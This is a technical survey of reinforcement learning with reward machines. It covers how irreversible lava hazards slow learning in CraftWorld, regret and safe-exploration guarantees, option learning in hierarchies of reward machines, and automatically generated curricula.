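| Task | Objects | Four rooms, no lava | Four rooms, lava | Increase | Small grid, no lava | Small grid, lava | Increase |
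|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUCKET | 2 | 670 | 12,950 | 19× | 170 | 800 | 4.7× |
| LEATHER | 2 | 450 | 8,900 | 20× | 180 | 690 | 3.8× |
| PAPER | 2 | 490 | 8,270 | 17× | 160 | 770 | 4.8× |
| SUGAR | 2 | 520 | 10,350 | 20× | 170 | 650 | 3.8× |
| BATTER | 3 | 920 | 46,840 | 51× | 180 | 1,200 | 6.7× |
| COMPASS | 3 | 980 | 55,080 | 56× | 180 | 1,040 | 5.8× |
| QUILL | 3 | 940 | 45,890 | 49× | 210 | 1,280 | 6.1× |

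The averages for the four rooms with lava are imprecise because they come from only five runs. The standard error is 6,940 episodes for BUCKET and 15,640 for COMPASS. The exact factors are uncertain, but every task became much harder.

The agent trains on one task per episode, and the counts seem to include episodes spent on the other six tasks. In the small grid without lava, the counts are all close to 7 × 25 = 175, the number of episodes the agent would need if every attempt succeeded. If the counts do include the other tasks, and the agent divided its episodes evenly, a random walk completed BATTER in about 19% of attempts in the four rooms without lava and about 0.4% with lava. The 0.4% figure is probably too high, because LHRM gives more episodes to tasks the agent is doing badly on.

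### Why the increase was smaller elsewhere

The small grid is one open room with a single lava cell and one object of each type, all in random positions. The increases there are close to a simple estimate. When the agent needs one particular object, it is about equally likely to reach that object or the lava first. It completes a two-object task in about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of its attempts, so it needs about four times as many episodes. In a three-object task, either of two objects will do at the start, so the chance is about 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The observed increases were 3.8 to 4.8 times for two objects and 5.8 to 6.7 times for three.

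The same calculation works in WaterWorld, a box of moving balls in which the agent steers its own ball and has to touch certain colours in order. There are two balls of each colour, and the harder version adds two balls of a forbidden colour. For tasks with two colours, the calculation again predicts a fourfold increase in the number of episodes. The number rose from 70–90 to 270–300, a factor of 3.3 to 4.1. For tasks with three colours in order, the calculation predicts an eightfold increase. When the agent explored these tasks by single actions, without options it had already learned, the number rose by factors of 6.7 and 7.3.

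In the four rooms, the agent did worse than such a calculation predicts. With four lava cells and one or two copies of each object, the predicted success rate for a two-object task is about 7%, but the episode counts imply only 1–2%. The layout is probably the reason. Every room has lava close to the path between its doors, so if the next object is in a different room, the agent has to pass near lava in each room it crosses. Even without lava, most random walks in the four rooms ran out of time, whereas nearly all succeeded in the small grid.

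### How the risk accumulates

Suppose each random step has a 1% chance of ending in lava. The agent then survives $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$:

| Steps | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

A risk of 1% per step is about right for the four rooms. Lava covers 2% to 4% of the cells, depending on whether the walls count, so an agent that moves forward on a third of its steps would enter lava on roughly 1% of its steps.

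If an agent moving at random would take $T$ steps to complete the task without lava, it survives that long with probability $0.99^T$. Doubling $T$ squares this probability, so a moderately longer task can be far harder. This helps explain why lava had a larger effect on the three-object tasks than on the two-object ones.

The walks that do succeed are unusually short. Suppose that, without lava, half of the successful walks take 100 steps and half take 400, for an average of 250. With lava, 37% of the short walks still succeed, but only 2% of the long ones do. Short walks then make up 95% of the successes, and the average falls to 114 steps.

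The experiments show the same pattern. In the four rooms, the goal traces that LHRM used for BATTER averaged 30.3 labels without lava and 11.9 with it. For BUCKET, the average fell from 16.6 to 7.8. (LHRM compresses its traces, so these are not numbers of steps.) Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that short traces speed up the learning of machines. But these traces probably come mostly from layouts where the agent starts close to the objects it needs, so they are not a representative sample of the task.

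### Accidents teach the agent nothing at first

Before its first success, the agent can't use reward to tell failure from not having succeeded yet, because the reward is 0 for both. If every Q-learning estimate starts at 0, the target is $0 + \gamma \times 0 = 0$ after a harmless step and also 0 after a step into lava, so the estimates stay the same however many times the agent falls in.

After the first success, the estimate for the last step rises above 0, and later updates spread the increase back to earlier steps. A step into lava then has a lower estimate than the safe steps next to it, because it gives up a reward that the agent has learned to reach. But getting that first success is the main difficulty in the four rooms with lava.

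The designer can avoid the problem by setting the initial estimates high, such as the value of 2 used in the office experiments. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is then 1.8 for an uneventful step and 0 for a fatal one, so the agent begins to avoid a danger after its first accident. A penalty for failure also works, but it has the drawbacks described above.

However, each accident also leaves a dead-end trace whose last label contains lava. A learner could use these traces to avoid lava long before its first success. LHRM saves them, but it does not learn its first machine until it has the goal traces, and the agent walks at random until then. Some of the fiftyfold increase is therefore due to LHRM itself, and an agent that learned from its early failures might need far fewer episodes.

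### Rejecting edges make the machine larger

Lava also makes the machine more complicated. Without lava, a machine for BATTER needs five edges and five states: nothing collected, only the first object, only the second, both, and task complete. With lava, it also needs a rejecting state and an edge to that state from each of the four unfinished states, for a total of six states and nine edges. The machines that LHRM learned had 5.4 edges on average without lava and 9.2 with it, slightly above the minimum because LHRM sometimes includes an unnecessary edge. BUCKET's machine went from three states and two edges to four states and four edges.

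A forbidden event that can happen at any time generally adds one rejecting edge for every unfinished state. If a task requires $k$ objects in any order and then a last one, the machine has $2^k$ unfinished states, so it needs $2^k$ rejecting edges. If $k = 5$, that is 32 edges for the single rule "never touch lava". Machines that call other machines grow less. The machine for BOOKQUILL, a task that combines two simpler ones, had four states and four edges both with and without lava, because the machines it calls contain the rejecting edges.

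The larger machines took longer to learn, but the difference was small. Learning the machines for all 13 CraftWorld tasks in the four rooms took 1,032 seconds without lava and 1,477 seconds with it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra proposition, the additional edges, and the need to reject dead-end traces. For BATTER alone, the time fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.3 seconds, possibly because the traces were shorter.

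### Separating the causes

Adding lava to the rooms changed three things at once. The agent could make an irreversible mistake, the mistake ended the episode, and the machine had to record it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did not test these changes separately, but the effect of each can be estimated.

The success rate falls because the mistake is irreversible. Once the agent touches lava, nothing it does later in the episode can count as success, so letting it keep walking until its steps ran out would not change its chance of success per episode.

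Ending the episode after a failure saves time. With a risk of 1% per step, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average. The 46,840 episodes for BATTER then amount to about 4.7 million steps, while the 920 episodes without lava took at most 920,000. Lava increased the number of episodes by a factor of 51, but the number of steps perhaps only by a factor of five or six. The number of steps matters more to a designer who trains in a simulator, but the number of episodes matters more for a robot that breaks when it fails, because nearly every episode ended in an accident. The disadvantage of ending the episode is that the agent goes back to its starting position and rarely sees the distant rooms. If it could continue after a failure, it could still learn where the objects are.

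LHRM had no machine for the task during the delay, so the rejecting edges did not contribute to it. They only added to the time it took to learn the machine afterwards. Removing the rejecting state from the machine but leaving the lava in the rooms would not make the first success easier to find.

### Guarantees that assume a way back

Theorists measure how efficiently an agent explores by its regret, which is the reward it loses over $T$ steps compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, extend their earlier work from 2023 and prove bounds on regret for tasks with reward machines. Their tasks have no episodes, and the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. For one version of their algorithm, regret grows at most in proportion to

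$$D^{\times}\sqrt{(Q^2E + O^2A)\,T}$$

Here $O$ is the number of environment states, $A$ the number of actions and $Q$ the number of machine states. $E$ is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. The diameter $D^{\times}$ describes how hard it is to get around. For each pair of product states, take the expected time to get from the first to the second with the fastest policy. $D^{\times}$ is the largest of these times. (It is different from the diameter in the penalty formula above, which measured the time to the end of an episode.)

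If the machine has an absorbing rejecting state, the agent can't get from $u_R$ back to $u_0$. The diameter is then infinite, and so is the bound. Bourel and colleagues base their algorithm on the older algorithm UCRL2, which has guarantees only for communicating decision processes, where the agent can get from any state to any other.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that almost all methods with exploration guarantees assume ergodicity, which informally means that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the word more strictly, to mean roughly that the agent keeps returning to every state under every fixed policy. Most physical systems don't satisfy even the looser definition. For example, a robot helicopter can't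 recover on its own after a crash. The usual exploration methods favour states the agent has rarely visited, which works if every mistake is reversible but also draws the agent towards lava it has not yet entered.

Resetting the environment after each episode is one way to restore the assumption. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study episodes with a fixed length of $H$ steps, so a failure affects at most the rest of the episode. Their regret bound doesn't depend on the diameter. For large enough $T$, and if $OA$ is at least $H$, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{HOAT}$, which doesn't include the number of machine states, $Q$. Even for a standard algorithm that ignores the structure of the machine, the lower limit on regret grows only with $\sqrt{Q}$, so going from five machine states to six would raise that limit by about 10%. This fits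 the CraftWorld results, where the rejecting state itself caused little of the difficulty. However, Lin and Zhang assume that the agent already knows the machine, while LHRM has to learn it.

Such a bound describes how regret grows, but it is far too loose to predict how many episodes learning takes in CraftWorld. A single four-room layout has about 400 combinations of cell and direction and perhaps three actions. With $H = 1{,}000$, it takes about 1.2 billion episodes for the bound on average regret per episode to fall below 1, which is the most the agent can earn in an episode. Regret also doesn't count accidents, since falling into lava loses the agent no more reward than running out of time. Resetting the environment also requires someone to repair or replace whatever the agent broke.

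Moldovan and Abbeel take a different approach and require the agent to keep a way back while it explores. The agent has a belief $\beta$ about how the environment might work, and someone may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would take the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$:

$$E_\beta\, E_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,E_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\big] \ge \delta$$

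$S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall happens, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. For a task with a reward machine, the designer would have to count acceptance as getting home, because the agent can't leave $u_A$, just as it can't leave $u_R$.

The same return policy must work in every possibility the agent considers. Suppose the agent knows that one of two exits from a state leads home, but not which one. A way home certainly exists, but the agent could pick the wrong exit, so going to that state is unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states is not enough, because the same action in the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

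Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It keeps the safety guarantee but may rule out some good exploration policies. Their method explored better than classical exploration methods in experiments that included Martian terrain.

The approach works only if the agent can learn something about a state before it goes there. The CraftWorld agent could do this because it sees the whole grid, including the lava, at every step, but the office agent finds decorations only by walking into them.

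## Options in a hierarchy of reward machines

Tasks in CraftWorld build on one another. In a recipe from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' slides, a cake needs batter and sweetened milk, the milk needs a bucket, and the bucket needs iron. A hierarchy of reward machines follows this structure by letting the machine for one task call the machines for its parts. The agent learns an option for each part and can reuse it in every task that calls the same machine.

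### How one machine calls another

An edge in an ordinary reward machine has a condition on the label. In a hierarchy, the edge also names a machine to call, and the label must satisfy the condition, known as the context of the call, when the call starts. The top machine is the root, and the bottom one is a leaf machine with a single accepting state. The leaf returns control immediately, so an edge that calls it works like an ordinary edge. A machine's height is the largest number of nested calls between it and the leaf. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines.

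BOOK has height 2. The agent has to make paper and leather in either order and then go to one more object. PAPER and LEATHER, which have height 1, each require a raw material and then a visit to the same workplace. Call the four objects cane, hide, bench and table. With lava added, a designer could write the machines like this:

| Machine | State | Machine it calls | Context or condition | Next state |
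|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOK | $b_0$ (nothing made) | PAPER | not hide and not lava | $b_1$ |
| | $b_0$ | LEATHER | not lava | $b_2$ |
| | $b_0$ | leaf | lava | $b_R$ |
| | $b_1$ (paper made) | LEATHER | any label | $b_3$ |
| | $b_2$ (leather made) | PAPER | any label | $b_3$ |
| | $b_3$ (both made) | leaf | table and not lava | $b_A$ |
| | $b_3$ | leaf | lava | $b_R$ |
| PAPER | $p_0$ (no cane) | leaf | cane and not lava | $p_1$ |
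| | $p_0$ | leaf | lava | $p_R$ |
| | $p_1$ (has cane) | leaf | bench and not lava | $p_A$ |
| | $p_1$ | leaf | lava | $p_R$ |

LEATHER is the same as PAPER, with hide in place of cane and states $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_A$ and $l_R$.

A call starts only when the label satisfies the context *and* takes the called machine out of its initial state. An empty label therefore leaves BOOK in $b_0$, while the label {cane} starts PAPER and moves it to $p_1$ in the same step. BOOK then has to wait until PAPER finishes. The call stack records where to resume:

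| Label | Current machine and state | Call stack |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | BOOK, $b_0$ | empty |
| {cane} | PAPER, $p_1$ | return to BOOK at $b_1$ |
| {hide} | PAPER, $p_1$ | return to BOOK at $b_1$ |
| {bench} | BOOK, $b_1$ | empty |
| {hide} | LEATHER, $l_1$ | return to BOOK at $b_3$ |
| {lava} | LEATHER, $l_R$ | return to BOOK at $b_3$ |

The first {hide} has no effect because PAPER is waiting for the bench. Without the stack, $p_1$ would be ambiguous, because an agent that began with paper should continue from $b_1$ after the bench, but one that had already made leather should continue from $b_3$. Each stack entry also records the calling machine, the state it called from, the machine it called, and the conditions that applied. Since no machine can call itself, each machine appears in the stack at most once, so the number of possible stacks is finite. The product state now consists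 of the environment state, the current machine and its state, and the stack.

### Rejection in any machine fails the whole task

The task has failed in the last row of the trace, although BOOK never reached $b_R$. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' definition, the hierarchy rejects a trace if the trace leads to a rejecting state in any of its machines. A rejecting state has no outgoing edges, and only an accepting state returns control to the caller, so LEATHER never finishes and BOOK never reaches $b_3$.

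This rule suits lava, because no later action can undo entering it, but not failures that matter only to one part of a task. Suppose the agent could also buy paper in a shop. Spoiling a sheet should then send the agent to the shop, but if PAPER had a rejecting state for spoiled paper, reaching it would end any task that called PAPER. The designer would have to record the spoiled sheet in an ordinary state from which the agent can still get paper.

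Global rejection also explains why machines with calls need fewer lava edges. BOOK has none from $b_1$, because the label {lava} starts LEATHER and sends it straight to $l_R$. From $b_3$ the agent only has to reach the table, which involves no other machine, so BOOK needs its own lava edge there. Without that edge, BOOK would accept an agent that crossed lava on the way to the table, unless the environment had already ended the episode. BOOK also needs a lava edge from $b_0$, where lava could otherwise start PAPER and LEATHER at once. The machines that LHRM learned fit this pattern. MILKBUCKET calls BUCKET and then requires one more object, and adding lava raised the number of edges in its root from two to three. The extra edge presumably covers the last part of the task.

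### How much larger a single machine can be

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, which accepts and rejects exactly the same traces. They also prove that the number of states and edges in this machine can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy's root.

Their proof uses a hierarchy with one machine per level. Each machine has three states in a row, joined by two edges. In the bottom machine, the edges require the events $a$ and $b$. In every other machine, both edges call the machine one level below. To turn the hierarchy into a single machine, replace each call with a copy of the called machine. The copy needs no initial or accepting state of its own, because the states at the two ends of the replaced edge take their place. If $N_i$ is the number of states after replacing all calls in the machine at height $i$, then

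$$N_1 = 3, \qquad N_i = 3 + 2(N_{i-1} - 2) = 2N_{i-1} - 1,$$

which gives $N_h = 2^h + 1$ for a root of height $h$. The single machine has $2^h$ edges. The hierarchy has only $3h$ states and $2h$ edges, leaving out the leaf. At height 10, that is 1,025 states against 30.

The single machine has no stack, so it needs a separate copy of the states for each call to track which call it is in. A hierarchy stores each machine once and uses the stack to track the current call.

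The proof leaves out rejecting states, but adding lava to the example makes the difference larger. In the single machine, each of the $2^h$ unfinished states needs its own lava edge, which adds 1,024 edges at height 10. The hierarchy needs only two, both in the bottom machine, because all waiting for events happens there.

A hierarchy doesn't always save space, though. If each machine in the example had only one edge, the single machine would have two states at any height, while the hierarchy would have $2h$. The saving comes from calling the same machine more than once. For BOOK without lava, the smallest single machine has 8 states, while BOOK, PAPER and LEATHER have 11 in total. But the hierarchy's largest machine has only 5 states, and other tasks can also use PAPER.

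### What the two kinds of option learn

The agent has an option for every edge. If an edge's condition is an "or", each alternative gets its own option. A formula option uses primitive actions to make a condition true, such as reaching the bench. A call option completes a called machine, such as PAPER, by choosing other options. The agent keeps choosing options until it picks a formula option, which selects the next action.

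Each formula $\phi$ has its own neural network, which estimates $q_\phi(s,a)$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for making $\phi$ true. PAPER and LEATHER share the network for the bench. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with label $L'$, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

$$y = r_\phi(L') + \gamma \max_{a'} q_\phi(s', a').$$

The reward $r_\phi(L')$ is 1 if the label satisfies $\phi$ and 0 otherwise. The second term, the future value, is 0 if the label satisfies $\phi$ or the environment signals a dead-end. All formula networks learn from the same store of past steps, so a step taken on the way to the hide can also improve the option for the bench.

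Each machine $M$ has another network for choosing calls, which estimates the value of call $c$ in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$. If the call takes $k$ steps and ends in $s'$ and $u'$, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma^k \max_{c'} q_M(s', u', c').$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward from $M$ during those steps, which is positive only if $M$ reaches its accepting state. The future value is 0 if $u'$ is accepting or rejecting. (The network also receives the context of the call, which the formula omits.)

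As an example at the lower level, suppose the agent is heading for the bench and faces a lava cell, with the bench just behind it. It can step forward into the lava or turn left and go around, which takes seven steps including the first turn. At the higher level, suppose BOOK is in $b_3$ and the table is 12 steps away. BOOK has two edges from $b_3$, so it can choose the option for the table or the one for lava. With the discount factors in the CraftWorld experiments, 0.9 for formula options and 0.99 for call options, the targets are:

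| Level | Choice | Reward | Future value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench option | step into lava | 0 | 0 (dead-end) | 0 |
| | turn left | 0 | $0.9 \times 0.9^5$ | 0.53 |
| BOOK in $b_3$ | run the lava option | 0 | 0 (rejecting state) | 0 |
| | run the table option | $0.99^{11}$ | 0 (accepting state) | 0.90 |

Without the cut-off for dead-ends, the target for stepping into the lava could be as high as $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ because the bench is one step beyond, and the agent would learn to walk through the lava.

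The cut-off for a call option depends on the machine's state, but the cut-off for a formula option depends only on whether the environment has ended the episode in failure. Suppose a designer adds a rejecting edge for stepping on a carpet, but the environment lets the episode continue. The bench option would lose no future value by crossing the carpet, so it would take that route whenever it was shorter. Changing the formula to "bench and not carpet" wouldn't help, because the formula applies only to the label at the end of the route. Ending the episode as a failure whenever the machine rejects would trigger the formula option's cut-off too.

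### When an event interrupts an option

The machine responds to labels regardless of what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the agent starts BOOK by choosing LEATHER and sets out for the hide. Its list of running options now contains LEATHER and the hide option, and the call stack is empty. If the agent steps on the cane on the way, the machine moves to $p_1$ in PAPER, and neither running option fits the machine's state any more.

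After each step, the agent checks its running options from the lowest level up. A formula option stops if the machine state or the stack has changed. A call option stops if its call is not in the stack. Here both options stop, and the agent adds PAPER to its running options, as if it had chosen PAPER at the start. It then chooses an option from $p_1$, such as the one for the bench. If it completes PAPER, BOOK's network learns from the run.

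The interruption also commits the agent to visiting the bench, because hides have no effect in $p_1$ until it has done so. If the way to the bench is dangerous, the agent would have done better to avoid the cane for now, but nothing trains the hide option to do so. The earlier option method of Toro Icarte and colleagues has a penalty term for options that leave their machine state by the wrong edge. A formula option has no such term, and its future value for reaching the hide continues through the cane's cell as if the option were not interrupted there.

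An option that can't succeed may also run for a long time. If no event changes the machine state, the option runs until the episode ends.

### Call options learn only from successful runs

Early in training, a call to PAPER may fail just because the agent hasn't yet learned to find the bench. If BOOK's network learned from such failures, its targets would keep changing as the lower options improved, which can make learning unstable. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore store a run for the call level only if the option achieved its goal.

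As a result, a call option can't represent the chance that a lower option will fail. Suppose a call succeeds with probability $p$ and has an average discounted value of $V$ when it does. Failure earns 0, so the call's expected value is $pV$, but the agent learns $V$.

Suppose BOOK can start with PAPER, which takes 10 steps, or LEATHER, which takes 14. After either one, the rest of the task is worth 0.8. If PAPER ends in lava 20% of the time and LEATHER never does, the values are:

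| First call | Value the agent learns | True value |
|---|---|---|
| PAPER | $0.99^{10} \times 0.8 \approx 0.72$ | $0.8 \times 0.72 \approx 0.58$ |
| LEATHER | $0.99^{14} \times 0.8 \approx 0.70$ | 0.70 |

The agent starts with PAPER, although LEATHER is better, as it is whenever PAPER's risk of failure is above about 4%. More training doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent discards the runs that would reveal it.

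This may matter little in CraftWorld once training is complete, because the agent's moves have their intended effect and a well-trained option can avoid lava every time, so $p$ is close to 1. It matters more on a slippery floor, where some risk always remains, or while the lower options are still unreliable. LHRM moves on to harder tasks once the average return on every easier one is above 0.85, so an easier task may still fail in up to 15% of attempts. If PAPER and LEATHER each succeed 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the agent completes both in 72% of attempts.

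For the same reason, the zero for rejecting states protects the agent less than the formula suggests. When the agent falls into lava on its way to the bench, the bench option has failed, so the call level stores nothing. Only the lava option can achieve its goal by reaching a rejecting state. The call level therefore learns not to aim for lava, but it doesn't learn which other calls tend to end there. The information also doesn't move up the hierarchy. If PAPER chooses its lava option, PAPER's network learns from the run, but BOOK's doesn't, because the call to PAPER failed.

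The lava option also adds accidents during training. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching lava, so the agent learns to walk there efficiently. In a shorter 2022 version of the work, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues count this among the extra difficulties of the lava grid, because the agent has to learn policies that reach the lava and then learn not to choose them. Even late in training, the agent makes a random choice 10% of the time, so in $b_3$, where one of the two edges is for lava, it would choose the lava option on about 5% of its visits. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoided this problem in the office by leaving out options for bad endings.

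The 2022 version describes updating the call level for all options that stop, and does not mention filtering for success. The 2023 paper reports no comparison of the two rules. A designer could also keep the filter and use recent attempts to estimate each call's success rate $p$ separately. Multiplying $p$ by the learned value $V$ gives $pV$, and older failures would gradually drop out of the estimate.

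### When tasks disagree about what is forbidden

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same dead-ends. The formula networks need this assumption because they learn from steps in every task and their input doesn't identify the agent's current task.

Suppose a second task allows the agent to cross lava, and the agent again faces lava with the bench just beyond it. The target for stepping forward is 0 in BOOK and 0.9 in the second task, but the network has one estimate for both, and training pulls it towards the average. If half the stored steps come from each task, the estimate is about 0.45. This is below the 0.53 for going around, so the agent avoids the lava in both tasks and takes an unnecessary detour in the second. If more than about 59% of the steps come from the second task, the estimate exceeds 0.53 and the agent walks into the lava in BOOK as well. Its safety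 in BOOK would therefore depend on how often it had practised the other task.

The conflict is worse if the second task requires lava, such as to fill a bucket. If reaching lava always ends the episode in failure, the agent can never complete that task, but if the environment makes an exception, the networks again receive contradictory targets. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that evaluating the dead-end condition differently across shared steps makes learning unstable. They suggest letting policies depend on the dead-ends that apply. This is similar to the subgoals discussed later, which include what to avoid.

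### Good parts can make a bad whole

Even with perfect estimates, the method is designed to achieve only recursive optimality, where each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the parts below it. That policy may not be the best for the whole task, as the example of the two coffee machines showed.

Choosing the best policy for each part of a task can make the whole task impossible. Suppose the nearest hide is in a storeroom whose door locks behind the agent, and the bench and a more distant hide are outside. The best policy for the hide option is to enter the storeroom, because that earns the full reward sooner, but the agent then can't reach the bench. LEATHER can't specify the other hide, because both hides satisfy the same formula.

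This mistake is hard to detect because the call level stores only successful runs. From inside the storeroom, every attempt to reach the bench fails and lasts until the episode ends, so the call level never stores a run that starts there. LEATHER's network therefore estimates the value of being in the storeroom from similar states where the bench is within reach, and this estimate can stay high no matter how often the agent gets locked in.

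Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave globally optimal policies for future work. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the two hides different propositions, so that each has its own option, but must first know that the door locks.

### Hand-written hierarchies in the lava grids

To test policy learning separately from learning the reward machines, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues gave the agent handwritten machines. They compared three methods: options on a hierarchy of machines, the same option algorithm on the smallest equivalent single machine, and counterfactual updates on that single machine. Each method trained for up to 200,000 episodes in the four rooms with lava. They tested the agent without random actions every 100 episodes.

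On MILKBUCKET, the simplest of the three tasks in the main comparison, an agent using options learned about equally fast with the hierarchy and the single machine. On BOOKQUILL and CAKE, which take more steps, it learned faster with the hierarchy. Both option methods used the same formula options, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute the difference to the call options. The agent learned more slowly with counterfactual updates than with options, because it received no reward until it had completed the whole task.

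BOOK illustrates why the hierarchy has an advantage. Suppose every formula option works perfectly and the agent chooses among edges at random. A single machine has three edges from its initial state, for cane, hide and lava, and two from each of the next four states, one of them for lava. The agent finishes with probability $2/3 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/24$ and receives a reward only if it finishes. In the hierarchy, PAPER has its own reward, which the agent earns with probability 1/4 by choosing at random. Once the agent can complete PAPER and LEATHER reliably, random choices in BOOK succeed with probability $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$.

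Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that the hierarchy helped less in the grids without lava. They explain that without rejecting states, all the edges lead towards the goal, so the agent finishes the task whichever options it chooses, and its choices affect only how long it takes. The hierarchy also helped less in the small grid with lava and in WaterWorld, where even a poor agent often reaches what it needs. In one setting, the hierarchy learned later than the single machine. Each of its machines has a separate store of runs that must partly fill before learning starts, and calls to higher-level machines finish less often.

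If the lava options explain much of the hierarchy's advantage, a designer might get part of that advantage by deleting those options from a single machine. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so a hierarchy may add less than the results suggest for a designer who already knows which edges lead to failure.

The comparison with counterfactual updates has a different weakness. In CraftWorld, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over 100 million steps for counterfactual updates, but over 2 million steps for each formula option. An agent that moves mostly at random in the lava rooms survives for roughly 100 steps per episode, so 200,000 episodes would be about 20 million steps. By then, the agent with counterfactual updates would still choose about 82% of its training actions at random. It would rarely get far into a long task, which could explain some of its slower learning.

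As in the office experiments, the results don't include accidents between tests. They are evidence that a hierarchy can speed up learning when there is lava, but they don't show whether it reduces the number of times the agent falls in while learning.

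## Curricula that choose their own tasks and layouts

LHRM trains on a fixed, designer-written list of tasks, starting with the simplest. A program that generates its own tasks and layouts can offer far more variety, but many of its combinations are impossible. A random office might have no coffee machine, or a row of decorations across its only corridor. If only success earns a reward, every episode on an impossible combination returns 0, and the agent learns nothing about the task.

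### How many random pairs are impossible

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in Minigrid, a family of grid environments with rooms, doors, keys, balls and coloured squares. Each task was a reward machine with one to five sequential steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When they drew the steps at random from 889 propositions, regardless of the layout, only 2.7% of the task and layout pairs were solvable. Drawing only steps that mention objects in the layout raised this to 83.4%. The remaining pairs were unsolvable because of locked doors, for instance when the only key to a door was behind it.

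Longer tasks are much less likely to be solvable. These are the figures for the largest layouts, with six rooms and 17 to 20 objects:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, steps drawn from all propositions | 30.9% | 10.6% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Solvable, steps drawn from objects in the layout | 85.8% | 80.9% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 75.1% |

The combined figures for all layouts imply that about four-fifths of the solvable pairs have single-step tasks when tasks and layouts are sampled independently. An agent that trains on independently sampled pairs wastes most of its episodes and gets hardly any practice at sequences.

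### Planning the curriculum before training

*Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) presents AGCL, a method that chooses the training tasks before the agent takes any steps. AGCL needs a finite-state machine for the target task and a description of the environment that lists the types of object and how many of each there can be. For each machine state, it generates layouts from which the agent can reach that state. If the state records that the agent has a tree, for example, the layout must start with at least one tree.

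This removes some impossible layouts, but the description in their gridworld gives only the size of the grid and the number of objects, not where the objects are. A check like this would therefore accept a layout in which lava surrounds the only tree.

AGCL then lists the paths through the machine from the initial state to an accepting one, and combines them with the layouts to get candidate curricula. For each candidate, it scores the jump from one task to the next as the increase in similarity to the target task, averaged over the starting situation and the goal. It picks the candidate with the lowest average jump, on the theory that an agent transfers more knowledge between similar tasks.

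The average is a weak guide, however, because the similarities of the intermediate tasks cancel out. Suppose the first task has a similarity of 0.2 to the target. A curriculum with an intermediate task of similarity 0.6 has jumps of 0.4 and 0.4, while one with an intermediate task of similarity 0.3 has jumps of 0.1 and 0.7. Both add up to 0.8, so the two curricula get the same score even though the first progresses more evenly. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not work for every task and plan to give it a better theoretical basis.

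In their main experiment, the agent had to collect two trees and a rock and then craft a pogo stick. AGCL produced a sequence of four tasks and a graph of six tasks in which the agent could learn separate skills in parallel and then combine them. Shukla and colleagues compared both with five baselines: learning from scratch, reward shaping based on the machine, Q-learning for reward machines, and two curriculum methods that don't use a machine. Over 10 trials, both versions of AGCL learned faster than every baseline, even counting the steps spent on the easier tasks, and the graph version learned faster than the sequence. The advantage over the best baseline after 10 million steps was statistically significant.

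AGCL also beat the baselines when the environment contained irrelevant objects, when the description of the environment was noisy, and in two robot simulations. When it considered only a quarter of the candidate curricula, it learned more slowly but still beat them.

The pogo-stick task includes an avoidance condition, since the agent must not craft the pogo stick until it has the materials. But AGCL builds its curriculum only from paths that end in acceptance, so no training task is about failure. Shukla and colleagues report how fast the agents learned but not how often they broke the condition.

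### Letting the layouts follow the agent's progress

A curriculum planned in advance doesn't change if the agent struggles. In self-paced learning, a program adjusts the layouts during training based on the agent's results. *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu and Topcu, 2023) adds a reward machine to this approach. The task stays the same, while a list of numbers called the context, $c$, determines the layout.

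In their main example, the agent has to go through a door, pick up a key, unlock a second door and reach a goal. The context gives the positions of the two doors. The designer specifies a target distribution $\varphi$ over contexts, and training starts from an easier distribution. At each update, the program chooses a new distribution $\varrho_\nu$ by solving

$$\max_\nu \; \hat J(\nu) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\varrho_\nu \,\|\, \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\varrho_\nu \,\|\, \varrho_{\text{prev}}) \le \varepsilon$$

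$\hat J(\nu)$ is an estimate of the agent's return on layouts from the new distribution. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The program therefore favours layouts where the agent does well, moves the distribution towards the target as $\alpha$ grows, and never changes it by more than $\varepsilon$ in one update. If the target distribution contains impossible layouts, the curriculum will eventually move towards them.

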